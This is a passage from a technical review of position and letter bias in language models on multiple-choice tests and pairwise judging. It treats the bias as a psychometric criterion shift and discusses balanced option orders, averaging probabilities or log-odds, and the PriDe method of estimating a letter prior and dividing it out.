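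However, cyclic orders keep most neighbours together. In three of the four rotations, the option that started second still directly follows the one that started first. This could matter if a model confuses an answer with a similar one next to it. In *SCOPE*, Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025) placed the most similar wrong option either next to the correct one or away from it. Claude 3 Haiku chose that wrong option 43.6% of the time when it was next to the correct one and 33.4% when it was further away (apparently as a share of errors), while accuracy barely changed. Khan and colleagues partly address this by adding the four rotations of the reversed list, which takes eight runs instead of the 24 needed to cover every order.

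Before running an experiment with any of the balanced designs, researchers can quickly check the trial list by scoring a program that always answers A. *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026), which ran 400 three-option items in three rotations, confirmed that such a program would score exactly one third. Any other score would mean the trial list contains a mistake.

Worked examples in the prompt need to be balanced as carefully as the test questions. According to *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, the gap between the best and worst positions for the correct answer was 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B with no examples and 56.9 points with five examples from a standard set. An experimenter who balances only the test questions may end up measuring the effect of the examples instead of the model's own preferences.

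### Separating the letter from the place

*PageRecall* (2026), a study of question answering over scientific papers, reports that over 50 questions the system chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times. D was always the last option, so the counts fit a preference for the letter D and a preference for the last position equally well.

Three different swaps are possible when option X stands at A and option Y below it at B:

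- Swapping only the texts puts Y at A and X at B. Each option changes both letter and place.
- Swapping the whole lines puts "B. Y" above "A. X". Each option keeps its letter and changes place.
- Swapping only the letters puts "B. X" above "A. Y". Each option keeps its place and changes letter.

*PageRecall* used the first kind of change and took a majority vote. This reduces the effect of the preference but doesn't show whether it is for a letter or a position. Most published reordering studies have the same limitation. The trial set must also include the second or third kind of change to separate letter preferences from position preferences.

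Zheng and colleagues used the third. For each letter, they calculated recall, the share of questions the model got right among those whose correct answer had that letter. They measured bias as the standard deviation of recall across letters. For gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU, this was 5.5 points in the ordinary format. They then shuffled the letters so that B, for example, could label any line. This should have averaged out the effect of any position preference on each letter's recall, but the standard deviation barely changed, at 5.1. When they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option, it fell to 1.0. They concluded that the model's preference was mainly for the letters.

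Shuffling the letters and removing them both change the task as well. A list lettered B, D, A, C is unusual, and accuracy fell from 67.2% to 63.9% with shuffled letters. Without letters, gpt-3.5-turbo had to generate a whole answer, so the drop from 5.5 to 1.0 may partly reflect the new way of answering. For the open models, Zheng and colleagues compared the probabilities of the option texts, adjusted for length, which usually lowered accuracy. The result also did not hold for every model. Without letters, llama-30B and falcon-40B still had pronounced preferences, and the spread for two Llama 2 models rose slightly on some benchmarks, possibly because their letter and position preferences had been partly cancelling out.

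Replacing the symbols disturbs the task less. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* compared Latin letters, Cyrillic letters and digits on options shown without their question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first option 9.2%, 9.8% and 9.0% of the time, which suggests that its tendency to avoid the first position has little to do with the letter A. Its preference for the last position did depend on the symbols, ranging from 31.0% with digits to 47.7% with Cyrillic letters. But A, its Cyrillic counterpart and 1 are each the first symbol in a familiar series, so the test can't distinguish the effect of the first position from that of the first symbol. Separating the two requires breaking the sequence, which makes the list look odd.

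Another method is to put the same symbol before every answer option. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, used a dash, asked for the full text of the answer and matched the reply to the nearest option with a model that compares sentences. Across 13 models, the variance in accuracy between orders fell to about a third, with little loss of average accuracy. This works well for scoring a benchmark but is less useful for plotting a curve, because the experimenter can no longer read the logit of a single token for each option.

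Removing too many cues can break the task. Jeong and colleagues tested Claude 3 Haiku on MMLU with and without answer labels, and with the options in fixed or random order. Accuracy was 67.6% with labels and fixed order, 67.1% with fixed order only, 64.6% with labels only, and 23.8% with neither. They interpret the last score as evidence that the model had relied on shortcuts. This is doubtful because the model did well when only one cue was removed, and 23.8% is about what random answers would score. A fault in matching replies to options would produce the same score.

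*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, fairly describes the dispute as one in which researchers agree that the bias is large but disagree about its direction. It also reports an experiment by Brucks and Toubia that crossed five prompt features with two options each, producing 32 versions of each question, and found that GPT-4 chose one slot up to 91.67% of the time. Crossing the features is the right approach because whether one model favors letters or positions is weak evidence of what another will favor.

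### Trials with no better answer

When neither option is better, the choice depends only on the preference for a letter or position. This was the case for the listeners who heard three identical sounds, and it is the case for the example observer at d = 0, where the log-odds of A over B equal the bias, 2. The cleanest way to create this case for a language model is to use the same text for both options. Two different answers of equal quality make a more natural question, but the experimenter can't be sure that they are equally good to the model.

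The options needn't be equal to measure a model's bias toward "A". If the bias adds 2 to the log-odds of answering "A" and the evidence for the target is d, the log-odds are 2 + d when the target is A and 2 − d when it is B. Their average is 2 whatever d is. Equal options matter more when the experimenter sees only the answers, because the bias affects the answers most when the options are equal.

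Jeong and colleagues repeatedly give the model a "null prompt" with no semantic content and count which positions it chooses. Nowak and colleagues built 1,000 questions from random words, each with four random-word options and an arbitrary "correct" answer, so a model should score 25%. Some models scored above 95% when the options had letters and the prompt included five worked examples. When Nowak and colleagues moved the correct answer to a given position, they also moved it there in the examples, and the models copied the pattern. A content-free trial therefore measures a standing preference only if nothing else in the prompt points to an answer.

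Even when the question is hidden, the options alone can contain content that helps a model answer. Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, report that many models do far better than chance on such trials, and that the effect is stronger where a benchmark has leaked into the training data. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* describes a test for this, which puts the correct option in each of the four positions in turn and adds up the four accuracies. A model that ignores the content is right at each position as often as it picks that position, so the sum must be 1 whatever its position preference. The sum was 1.085 for Amazon's Nova Pro, close to 1. It was 1.427 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose accuracy ranged from 12.2% with the answer first to 65.0% with it last, and 2.009 for GPT-5.6, which had almost no position preference. Sonnet's answers reflected both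 content and position bias, which choice counts alone could not have separated.

Null prompts require the assumption that a model's preference on meaningless text carries over to real questions. Swapped pairs of real items don't require it, so they are the better main source of evidence, with null prompts as a check.

### Sizes in recent models

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* repeated the experiment on newer models, moving every correct answer to the same letter and having the models answer without reasoning first. The table shows its results alongside those for the two 2023 models. Each figure is the difference in MMLU accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst positions for the correct answer.

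| Model | No worked examples | Five worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| llama-30B | 27.0 | – |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 13.3 | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 |

The gaps have shrunk, but larger models don't always have smaller gaps. Qwen3-235B had a larger gap without examples than the 8-billion-parameter model in the same series, at 6.6. Language also affects the gap. When asked to think step by step, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese.

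Accuracy also understates how many answers change. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, reversed the options on 1,700 difficult questions. GPT-6.1-sol changed its answer on 170 of them: 56 from right to wrong, 62 from wrong to right and 52 from one wrong option to another. Its total number of correct answers rose by only six.

Commercial models often give different answers to an identical prompt, so not all of those changes come from the order. To measure this variation, Song and colleagues also sent each question eight times in the same order. Even then, GPT-6.1-sol changed its answer at least once on 18% of the questions. Using eight different orders raised the share of questions with a changed answer by only 2.1 to 7.2 percentage points across six general-purpose models. For Jev, a specialised model that returns probabilities over the listed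 candidates, the increase was about 26 points. In these trials each option kept its identifier when it moved, so a fixed preference for one identifier could not by itself have caused the changes.

Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, made a similar comparison on MMLU with pairs of calls. GPT-6.1-sol's two answers differed 1.7% of the time when the options were in the same order and 1.6% when the order changed. Of three closed models, only gpt-6-luna changed its answer clearly more often when the order changed (21.0% against 16.8%). Without repeats in the same order, an experimenter would have attributed nearly all of these changes to order.

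A balance of gains and losses after a shuffle can't replace repeated trials as a test for random responding. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of the American law school admission test, found that small models changed 25–30% of their answers after a shuffle, with about as many gains as losses, and took this as evidence of random responding. But a strong position bias would produce the same balance, because a random shuffle moves the correct answer into a favoured place about as often as out of it. The study's counts of the chosen letters are better evidence for its conclusion, since they did not differ significantly from uniform.

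### Why the items must run from hard to easy

A model that answers every item correctly shows no letter or position preference in its answers, however strong that preference is. Ok and colleagues give an exact limit on the share of unstable items, which are those where the chosen option changes across the n cyclic orders. Every unstable item produces at least one wrong answer among its n answers, and at an overall accuracy of p the average number of wrong answers per item is n(1 − p). The share of unstable items therefore can't exceed n(1 − p). With four options, this limit is 20% at 95% accuracy and 4% at 99%.

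High accuracy also limits how much bias the letter counts can show. In a balanced four-option design, the correct answer is at A on a quarter of the trials. A model with 95% accuracy therefore chooses A on at most 30% of trials, even if it picks A every time it is wrong. At 99% accuracy, the maximum is 26%. With 200 independent answers, the standard error of these percentages is about three points, so the model with 99% accuracy would look unbiased.

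Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, looked for the accuracy range in which position bias is detectable. Tamba ran every answer order of each question on gpt-4o-mini, claude-haiku-4-5, gemini-2.5-flash and grok-3 at temperature 0, using five MMLU subjects. This took 24,000 calls, or 50 questions per subject and model if each question ran once in each of the 24 orders. Tamba also registered falsifiable predictions before seeing half of the data.

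The statistics were a chi-squared test of the letter counts, Cramér's V and bootstrap confidence intervals. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), a study of models as judges, gives the formula for V when the comparison is with equal counts:

V = √(χ² / (N(n − 1)))

N is the number of answers and n the number of options. V is 0 when the model chooses all letters equally often and 1 when it always chooses the same one. *PageRecall*'s counts are 8, 8, 12 and 22, where equal counts would be 12.5 each, so χ² is 10.48 and V is 0.26. Chance would produce a χ² that large less than 2% of the time.

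Tamba detected position bias only in models whose base accuracy lay between roughly 60% and 95%. In the weaker of these models, accuracy declined steadily from A to D, which Tamba attributes to processing load. In a narrow band of capability, accuracy dropped only at D, which Tamba attributes to ambiguous content. Both explanations are interpretations, since the cause can't be inferred from the pattern of accuracies alone. Every frontier model scores above the detectable range on standard MMLU, so Tamba advises describing its bias there as "not measurable" rather than calling the model unbiased.

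The upper limit follows from the arithmetic, though its exact value depends on the number of trials. The lower limit is less general. Llama-30B had a gap of 27 points at 53.1% accuracy. In Khan and colleagues' data, Qwen3-0.6B was right 49.4% of the time and would have had to move about 15% of its answers to other letters to even out the counts. Tamba explains the lower limit by arguing that processing load masks differences between subjects, which is a narrower claim than saying that bias disappears on hard questions.

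A shifted criterion predicts the reverse. If the example observer always gives its more probable answer, swapping the options changes its choice exactly when d is between −2 and 2. Ok and colleagues found something like this in 41 open models. The items whose answers changed with the order were mostly those on which the model's two leading options had similar probabilities. The gap between those probabilities separated unstable from stable items with a median area under the ROC curve of 0.85. Human difficulty ratings predict these changes less consistently. In Song and colleagues' data, Jev changed its answer on about 30% of easy questions and 61–63% of hard ones. The increase was smaller for all six general-purpose models, and one of them changed its answers less often on the hard questions.

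The set should still include easy items because they reveal biased guessing, which leaves a gap between the two orders however easy the items are. If the model's log-odds are available, the ceiling effect largely disappears. At d = 6, the example observer's rates of choosing the target in the two orders differ by only about two percentage points, which 50 answers in each order could easily miss. The log-odds of choosing the target are 8 and 4, and half their difference gives the bias of 2 from a single pair of prompts.

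### A trial table for two options

Suppose the example observer's bias of 2 consists of 1.5 for the first place and 0.5 for the letter A. The ordinary format can't show this split, so the table adds a format in which B comes first. Each cell gives the log-odds of choosing the target and the corresponding share of choices.

| Evidence d | First, labelled A | First, labelled B | Second, labelled A | Second, labelled B |
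|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 (88.1%) | 1 (73.1%) | −1 (26.9%) | −2 (11.9%) |
| 1 | 3 (95.3%) | 2 (88.1%) | 0 (50.0%) | −1 (26.9%) |
| 2 | 4 (98.2%) | 3 (95.3%) | 1 (73.1%) | 0 (50.0%) |
| 4 | 6 (99.8%) | 5 (99.3%) | 3 (95.3%) | 2 (88.1%) |
| 6 | 8 (100.0%) | 7 (99.9%) | 5 (99.3%) | 4 (98.2%) |

In every row, the position bias is 1.5, which is half the difference between the average of the two "first" columns and the average of the two "second" columns. The letter bias is 0.5, which is half the difference between the average of the "A" columns and the average of the "B" columns. The evidence is the average of all four cells in the row.

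Comparing the two lists also checks whether the unusual lettering has disrupted the task. The outer two columns come from the normal list, with A above B, and the inner two come from the reversed list. Each pair should average d. If the reversed list makes the task harder for a real model, the inner pair will average less than d, and the shortfall will be larger on easy items than on hard ones. The letter bias measured with that list would then partly reflect a different task.

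Fifty items at each of the four levels above zero take 800 runs. Fifty pairs of identical options take another 100, because swapping two identical texts changes nothing. An experimenter who doesn't need to know whether the bias comes from the letter or the position can drop the inner columns and halve the number of runs. Either way, runs of the same item are not independent, and error bars that treat them as independent can be wrong. *Noise Out, Bias In* resampled each item's rotations independently for its standard intervals. It then recomputed its main paired comparisons with a bootstrap that resampled whole items, keeping each item's rotations together, and every comparison kept the same direction.

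## Averaging answers over option orders and its effect on the curve

After running each item in several orders, experimenters usually average the answers. With two options, they average the target's probability when it is A and its probability when it is B. The preference for A raises one probability and lowers the other, but these effects cancel fully only when the evidence for the two options is equal. At every other level of evidence, the bias still affects the averaged curve, making it rise too slowly.

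### The averaging formula

For any number of options, suppose that the model sees an item in K different orders. Let p_k(i) be the probability that it gives, in order k, to whichever letter option i has in that order. The averaged probability of option i, as Zheng and colleagues define it, is

P(i) = (1/K) Σ p_k(i)

where the sum runs over the K orders. This is *permutation averaging*. Zheng and colleagues mostly use cyclic orders, and got similar results from other sets of n orders that give each option each letter once. For gpt-3.5-turbo, which did not return probabilities, they drew 100 answers to each prompt and used the shares.

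Researchers also use the method when they want the probabilities themselves and not just a score. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) examines how human-like the answers of 18 open models are and averages the letter probabilities over four cyclic orders. Khan and colleagues define two alternatives. One averages the logarithms of the probabilities. The other picks the option that wins in the most orders and uses the averaged probability to break ties.

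When the options are equally good, the probability of each letter depends only on the bias. Over a full set of cyclic orders, each option appears once under every letter. The n letter probabilities add up to 1, so each option's average probability is exactly 1/n. With two options that is 50%, as the example observer's answers showed earlier. The averaged curve therefore has its point of subjective equality at d = 0, as it would without bias.

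In this sense, averaging removes position bias "by construction" (*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, 2026). That study used 439 pairs of responses to test models that return a probability with each verdict. Averaging over the two orders changed the models' accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points, and only the largest gain had a 95% interval that excluded zero.

Averaging over option orders does not remove a preference for an option's content, because that preference moves with the option. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana show this with two people who judged whether a vertical or a horizontal line was longer. Ulrich and Vorberg's fitting method, which forces the averaged curve through 50% where the two lines are physically equal, fitted these data badly. When García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana let the crossing point vary, they found that the vertical line had to be 1.5%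 shorter for one person and 4.5% shorter for the other to look as long as the horizontal one. Likewise, if a language model favours long answers, its averaged curve will cross 50% where the longer answer is somewhat worse.

### Why the averaged curve is too shallow

Under a shifted criterion with sensitivity a and bias b, the averaged probability of choosing the target is

m(d) = ½[σ(ad + b) + σ(ad − b)]

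Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, work out how steep this curve is for language models that judge which of two responses is better. The slope of m on the log-odds scale is its ordinary slope m′ divided by m(1 − m). The logistic function has the slope σ(1 − σ), which is the same at b and at −b, so

m′(0) = aσ(b)[1 − σ(b)]

At d = 0 the average is ½, so the divisor is ¼ and the log-odds slope is 4aσ(b)[1 − σ(b)]. Now let D be the observer's net preference for A between equal options, the share of A answers minus the share of B answers. Then D = 2σ(b) − 1, which is the same as tanh(b/2), and σ(b)[1 − σ(b)] equals (1 − D²)/4. The slope at equal evidence is therefore

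a(1 − D²)

For the example observer D is 0.76 and the factor is 0.42. More than half of its sensitivity has disappeared from the averaged curve.

Because the factor depends on the square of D, a slight preference does almost no harm and a strong one does a great deal.

| Choices of the favoured letter between equal options | D | Slope that remains at d = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.1 | 99% |
| 60% | 0.2 | 96% |
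| 70% | 0.4 | 84% |
| 80% | 0.6 | 64% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 36% |
| 95% | 0.9 | 19% |

The loss occurs because the two order-specific curves rise at different values of d. Around d = 0, the example observer nearly always chooses the target when it is A and seldom chooses it when it is B. Both curves are fairly flat there, so their average is too, even though each curve has a slope of 1 in log-odds.

Away from zero the loss shrinks but never quite vanishes. Liu and colleagues give the slope at any d as

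a[1 − (p_A − p_B)² / 4m(1 − m)]

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of choosing the target in the two orders. The bracket is below 1 whenever the two orders differ. For the example observer the slope is 0.51 at d = 1, 0.70 at d = 2 and 0.94 at d = 4. The ground lost near zero is not made up later, as the table shows.

| Evidence d | Averaged probability | Log-odds of that average | Average of the two log-odds |
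|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 61.1% | 0.45 | 1 |
| 2 | 74.1% | 1.05 | 2 |
| 4 | 93.9% | 2.74 | 4 |
| 6 | 99.1% | 4.68 | 6 |

On very easy items, the values in the third column remain about 1.3 units below the true evidence. If the experimenter defines the threshold as the evidence needed for 75% correct answers, the threshold is 1.10 for the unbiased observer and 2.07 for the biased one.

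The averaged curve is also no longer logistic, so the slope of a logistic curve fitted to it depends on the items. The fitted slope is about 0.44 when the evidence is spread evenly between −1 and 1, 0.64 when the evidence levels are 1, 2, 4 and 6, and 0.71 when they are only 4 and 6. An experimenter could easily mistake these for three different sensitivities. Liu and colleagues prove that with balanced orders, the fitted slope is above zero and below the true slope for any set of items.

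The expected curve is the same m(d) if the experimenter shuffles the options at random, shows each item once instead of twice, and pools the answers. Adding more items makes the estimate more precise but doesn't move it toward the true slope. Statisticians call the underlying property non-collapsibility. In a logistic model, averaging over one influence can change the apparent effect of another, even when the two are independent.

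Unbalanced orders add a further error, which can raise or lower the fitted sensitivity. Liu and colleagues calculate a case with a true sensitivity of 1, a bias of 1 and the better response shown first 40% of the time. Ignoring position gives a fitted sensitivity of 0.528. If the better response comes first 60% of the time instead, the fitted sensitivity is about 1.08. Balancing the orders removes this error and leaves only the factor 1 − D², which is 0.79 for a bias of 1.

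### What the flattening does to comparisons

With two options, averaging never changes which option comes out ahead under a shifted criterion, since m(d) exceeds 50% exactly when d is positive. The problem is therefore easy to overlook, because it doesn't affect a benchmark that only counts how often the averaged answer is correct.

*Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (Li and Ding, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for models that accept or reject a list of items one after another. Three commercial models each rated the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders, and their ratings depended on what had come before. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, accepted 73.0% of proposals right after a rejection and 66.6% right after an acceptance. The paper treats such influences as a shift added to each item's quality on the log-odds scale. Under this assumption, the average acceptance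 rate still rises with quality, so averaging over enough random orders will identify the best item, given a mild condition on how far apart the items are.

Averages over groups of items are less reliable, because they can rank the groups in the wrong order. Suppose every item in one group is at d = 2, while half the items in another are at d = 0 and half at d = 4.2. The second group has more evidence on average, 2.1 against 2, but the example observer's averaged score is lower for it, 72.5% against 74.1%. The curvature of the response function causes this reversal, so it can also happen with an unbiased observer. Li and Ding show that collecting more ratings does not remove the error, so the experimenter only becomes more confident in the wrong conclusion.

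Averaging is most misleading in comparisons of sensitivity between models. A second observer with no bias and a sensitivity of 0.6 scores 64.6% at d = 1 and 76.9% at d = 2, ahead of the example observer's averaged 61.1% and 74.1%, although the example observer is much more sensitive to the evidence. At d = 4 the example observer leads, with 93.9% against 91.7%. Ranking the two by their averaged slopes on hard items would therefore put the less sensitive observer first.

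The flattening may also explain why Zheng and colleagues found that cyclic averaging made the models' probability distributions much flatter. They compared the method to a mixture of experts that reaches more deliberate and moderately confident answers, but a shifted criterion would make the averaged distributions flatter without any added deliberation. The same caution applies when comparing averaged model probabilities with the spread of human answers, because a strongly biased model would look less certain than it is in either order.

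### Averaging log-odds instead

Averaging the log-odds from the two option orders before converting them to probabilities corrects for a shifted criterion. The average is ad, and half the difference between the two log-odds is b. The slope of the average is therefore exactly a at every level of evidence, as the last column of the table above shows.

For more than two options, the experimenter averages each option's log probability over the orders, takes exponentials and rescales the results to add up to 1. Under Luce's rule, every option receives the same total bias, which the rescaling removes. For the biased four-option observer described earlier, this method raises the averaged probability of the correct option from 67.3% to 71.1%, the same as for an unbiased observer.

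When Zheng and colleagues go on to estimate a letter prior, they assume this kind of bias, treating each observed probability as a preference for the letter multiplied by a belief about the content. Under that assumption, their formula leaves some of the bias in place because it averages plain probabilities, whereas averaging their logarithms would remove the bias exactly.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* averages probabilities, but *The Format is the Filter* (2026), another paper on models as judges, uses sums and differences like those above. It maps five verdicts, from "A much better" to "B much better", onto the numbers from +2 to −2. Half the difference between the verdicts in the two orders measures the preference for a response, and half their sum measures the preference for a slot. Among three judges, DeepSeek and Qwen had a small bias toward the second slot but still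 tracked quality, whereas a bias toward the first slot dominated Nemotron's verdicts.

Unlike log-odds, such a scale has endpoints, which can distort the estimates. Suppose a judge prefers a response by 2 points and the first slot by 1. Its scores should be 3 in one order and −1 in the other, but the scale stops at 2, so the 3 is recorded as 2. The formulas then return a preference of 1.5 and a slot bias of 0.5, both too small. *The Format is the Filter* warns of this distortion near the endpoints.

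Averaging log-odds requires the model's probabilities, or very good estimates of them. Counts of answers are a poor substitute on easy items. When the target is A at d = 4, the example observer chooses it 99.8% of the time, so more than three-quarters of samples of 100 answers will contain only A, making the estimated log-odds infinite. A single deterministic answer per order gives even less information, because the observer's two answers to an item disagree whenever d is between −2 and 2, and their average is therefore 50% throughout that range.

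For counts, it is better to fit a separate curve to each order and combine the slopes afterwards, as Ulrich and Vorberg recommend for human data. They average the inverse slopes, because the difference limen is proportional to the inverse of the slope. The example observer has a slope of 1 in both orders, so the combined slope is also 1. But when the slopes differ, the result depends on the type of average. The third observer in the earlier comparison, with slopes of 1.5 and 0.5, has a mean slope of 1, while the mean of its inverse slopes corresponds to a slope of 0.75. Neither figure is the observer's true sensitivity, because its sensitivity differs between the two orders.

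### When averaging probabilities is right

For a biased guess the advice is the opposite. With κ again the share of trials on which the observer guesses, the averaged curve is

m(d) = (1 − κ)σ(ad) + κ/2

The averaged curve no longer depends on the guessing preference g. It is an ordinary psychometric curve with sensitivity a, scaled to run from κ/2 to 1 − κ/2. This is Wichmann and Hill's formula with the lower and upper lapse rates both equal to κ/2, so a standard fitting program can recover a if it fits the two rates as a single free parameter.

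The heavily biased guesser from the earlier comparison, with κ = 0.762, has averaged answers of 55.5%, 59.1% and 61.5% at d = 1, 2 and 4. These averages cannot exceed 61.9% or fall below 38.1%. Subtracting the floor of 38.1% and dividing by the 23.8 points between the floor and the ceiling gives 73.1% at d = 1, which is a log-odds of 1, the true value. Averaging the log-odds gives 0.56 instead, as calculated earlier.

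A more plausible amount of guessing distorts the averaged log-odds mainly on easy items. If κ is 0.04 and every guess is "A", the averaged log-odds are 0.96 at d = 1, close to the correct value, but only 3.42 at d = 4. An experimenter who averaged log-odds on easy items would see the curve bend downward and might conclude that the model becomes less sensitive as the evidence grows.

The experimenter has to examine the results for the two option orders separately before combining them. If the log-odds gap between the orders stays constant from hard items to easy ones, averaging the log-odds is correct. If the gap in probability stays constant instead, the experimenter should average the probabilities and include a lapse rate in the fit. A real model may show a mix of the two patterns, and then neither average recovers its sensitivity exactly.

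Indecision limits both methods. For an observer who is undecided between −w and w, averaging the probabilities from the two orders gives ½[σ(d + w) + σ(d − w)], whatever the guessing preference ξ. This is the averaged curve for a shifted criterion with w in place of b, so with w = 2 the slope at zero is again 0.42. If the observer guesses evenly when undecided, the two orders have identical curves, so averaging log-odds leaves the slope at 0.42 and no rearrangement of the options can reveal the loss.

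### Tests on judge models

Liu and colleagues looked for the predicted attenuation in real verdicts. Their main data set covers 18 language models acting as judges on 990 questions. Each question comes with responses from a different pair drawn from 45 candidate models, and each judge gives a verdict on which is better. The true difference in quality is unknown, so it has to be estimated from the verdicts.

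To keep the estimates separate, they split the questions. They used 594 questions to estimate each judge's position bias from cases in which the judge had seen the same two responses in both orders. They then estimated the candidates' quality scores on the same questions. With the biases and scores held fixed, they fitted each judge's sensitivity twice on 198 other questions, once ignoring position and once including the estimated bias. If the derivation applies, the first sensitivity divided by the second should be close to 1 − D².

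Fifteen judges gave a usable ratio. Adding position to the model raised estimated sensitivity for 14 of them, and the 95% interval for the rise excluded zero for six. The correlation between the logarithms of the observed and predicted ratios was 0.99, and the observed ratios averaged 1.03 times the predicted ones (interval 0.98 to 1.08). The table shows eight of the judges, with a negative D meaning a preference for the second response.

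| Judge | D | Sensitivity, position ignored | Sensitivity, position included | Observed ratio | Predicted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3n-E4B | 0.79 | 0.289 | 0.610 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Llama-4-Scout | −0.71 | 0.356 | 0.672 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.48 | 0.353 | 0.415 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| cogito-v2-109B | −0.41 | 0.351 | 0.409 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.36 | 0.625 | 0.713 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
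| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.36 | 0.202 | 0.235 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| kimi-k2-thinking | 0.12 | 0.931 | 0.960 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| deepseek-chat | −0.06 | 0.646 | 0.642 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

Including position in the fit changes how the models rank on sensitivity. Gemma-3n-E4B looks less sensitive than Llama-3.3-70B when the fit ignores position, but clearly more sensitive when the fit includes it. Qwen2.5-7B stays near the bottom either way, so position bias does not explain its low sensitivity.

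The correlation of 0.99 depends heavily on gemma-3n-E4B and Llama-4-Scout. For 11 of the 15 judges, the predicted loss is 13% or less, so there is little loss to explain. Gemma's observed loss is also smaller than predicted. An error in this direction is expected, because the factor 1 − D² holds only when the responses are close in quality, and the attenuation weakens as the quality gap grows.

A more serious limit is that the test cannot confirm that the judges have a shifted criterion. Near equal quality, any judge's averaged answers rise with quality at some rate. To get a sensitivity, the fit that ignores position divides this rate by ¼, and the fit that includes position divides it by σ(b)[1 − σ(b)], so the ratio of the two sensitivities is 1 − D² whatever process produced the answers. The biased guesser with κ = 0.762 would therefore pass the test too. Near d = 0, its fitted sensitivity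 would be 0.24 without a position term and 0.57 with one, which gives the predicted ratio of 0.42, although its true sensitivity is 1. The experiment shows how much the choice of model matters for real judges, but not that the adjusted sensitivities are the true ones. Including position also improved the predictions for unseen questions, but Liu and colleagues did not compare any model that contained a biased guess.

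They also tested averaging directly on the cases in the same data that had both orders, which made up 64% of all verdicts. They averaged each judge's answers and fitted sensitivities to the averages. Because this fit estimated the quality scores afresh, they multiplied each sensitivity by the spread of the scores to make the fits comparable. The sensitivity from averaging was only 54% of the value from a fit with a position term for Llama-4-Scout, and 71% for gemma-3n-E4B. The median over the 15 judges was 93%. Swapping and averaging therefore lowers the measured sensitivity only slightly for a typical judge, and the large reductions occur in the few judges with a strong preference.

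The three remaining judges had the strongest preferences, with D above 0.9, and the correction failed for them. GLM-4.5-Air had a fitted sensitivity of zero when the fit ignored position. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and Mixtral-8x7B had a fitted sensitivity of zero when the fit included position, so their ratios were undefined. The DeepSeek model chose the first response in more than 99% of its verdicts on swapped pairs. Such verdicts carry almost no information about quality, and averaging cannot recover it. The log-odds behind the verdicts might still change with the evidence, which an experimenter with access to the probabilities could check.

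## Estimating the letter prior and dividing it out

Averaging log-odds over the option orders removes a shifted criterion exactly, but the model has to answer every question in every order. If its preference for each letter is the same on all questions, the experimenter can measure that preference on a small sample and correct the answers to the other questions after running each one once. Zheng and colleagues based their method PriDe ("debiasing with prior estimation") on this idea. The *letter prior* is the probability the model would give each letter if the content of the options made no difference.

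### PriDe step by step

PriDe assumes that the probability of a letter is the product of the model's prior for that letter and its belief in the option beside it:

p_k(i) = prior(i) × belief_k(i) / Z_k

Here p_k(i) is the probability of letter i in order k, belief_k(i) is the model's belief in the option that has letter i in that order, and Z_k makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is Luce's choice rule, with the prior as the bias weight and the belief as the evidence weight. It requires that reordering the options changes neither the model's belief in an option nor its prior over letters. In an ordinary list, each letter always appears in the same position, so the prior also includes any position bias.

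The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a small random sample of items, such as 5%, and run each one in all n cyclic orders.
2. For each item, average the logarithm of every letter's probability over the orders. Logarithms turn the product into a sum: log prior + log belief − log Z. Each letter stands beside each option exactly once, so the beliefs add the same amount to every letter's average, and so do the Z terms. The averages then differ only in the log priors.
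3. Take the exponentials of these averages and rescale them to add up to 1, an operation called the softmax. The result is the item's own prior.
4. Average the priors of the sampled items to get one global prior.
5. Run every other item once, divide each letter's probability by the global prior for that letter, and rescale.

No step uses the correct answers.

For an item at d = 1, the example observer answers A with a probability of 95.3% when the target is A and 73.1% when the target is B. Averaged over the two orders, the log probabilities are −0.18 for A and −2.18 for B. They differ by 2, so the softmax gives a prior of 88.1% for A and 11.9% for B. The log-odds of this prior equal the average log-odds of answering A over the two orders. As shown earlier, this average is 2 at every d, so hard and easy items give the same prior.

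Dividing by this prior subtracts 2 from the log-odds of A. When the target is A, the log-odds of choosing it fall from d + 2 to d, and when the target is B, they rise from d − 2 to d. Both curves now match the unbiased observer's curve. The slope is still 1, because adding or subtracting a constant doesn't change a line's slope.

The correction also fixes the slope of 2.33 produced by the unlucky shuffle described earlier, which put the target at B on all the hard items. The corrected log-odds of choosing the target are 1 at d = 1 and 4 at d = 4, so the slope is 1.

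### A prior that drifts with the evidence

The calculation goes wrong if the observer has a different kind of bias. Suppose a biased guesser ignores the content on 40% of trials and then picks A nine times out of ten (κ = 0.4, g = 0.9), with a sensitivity of 1 on the other trials. With no evidence, it answers A 66% of the time in both orders, so the estimated prior has log-odds of 0.66. At d = 3, it answers A 93.2% of the time when the target is A and 38.8% when the target is B. The corresponding log-odds are 2.61 and −0.45, so the estimated prior is their mean, 1.08. The estimate is more than half again as large as it was with no evidence, even though the guessing habit is the same.

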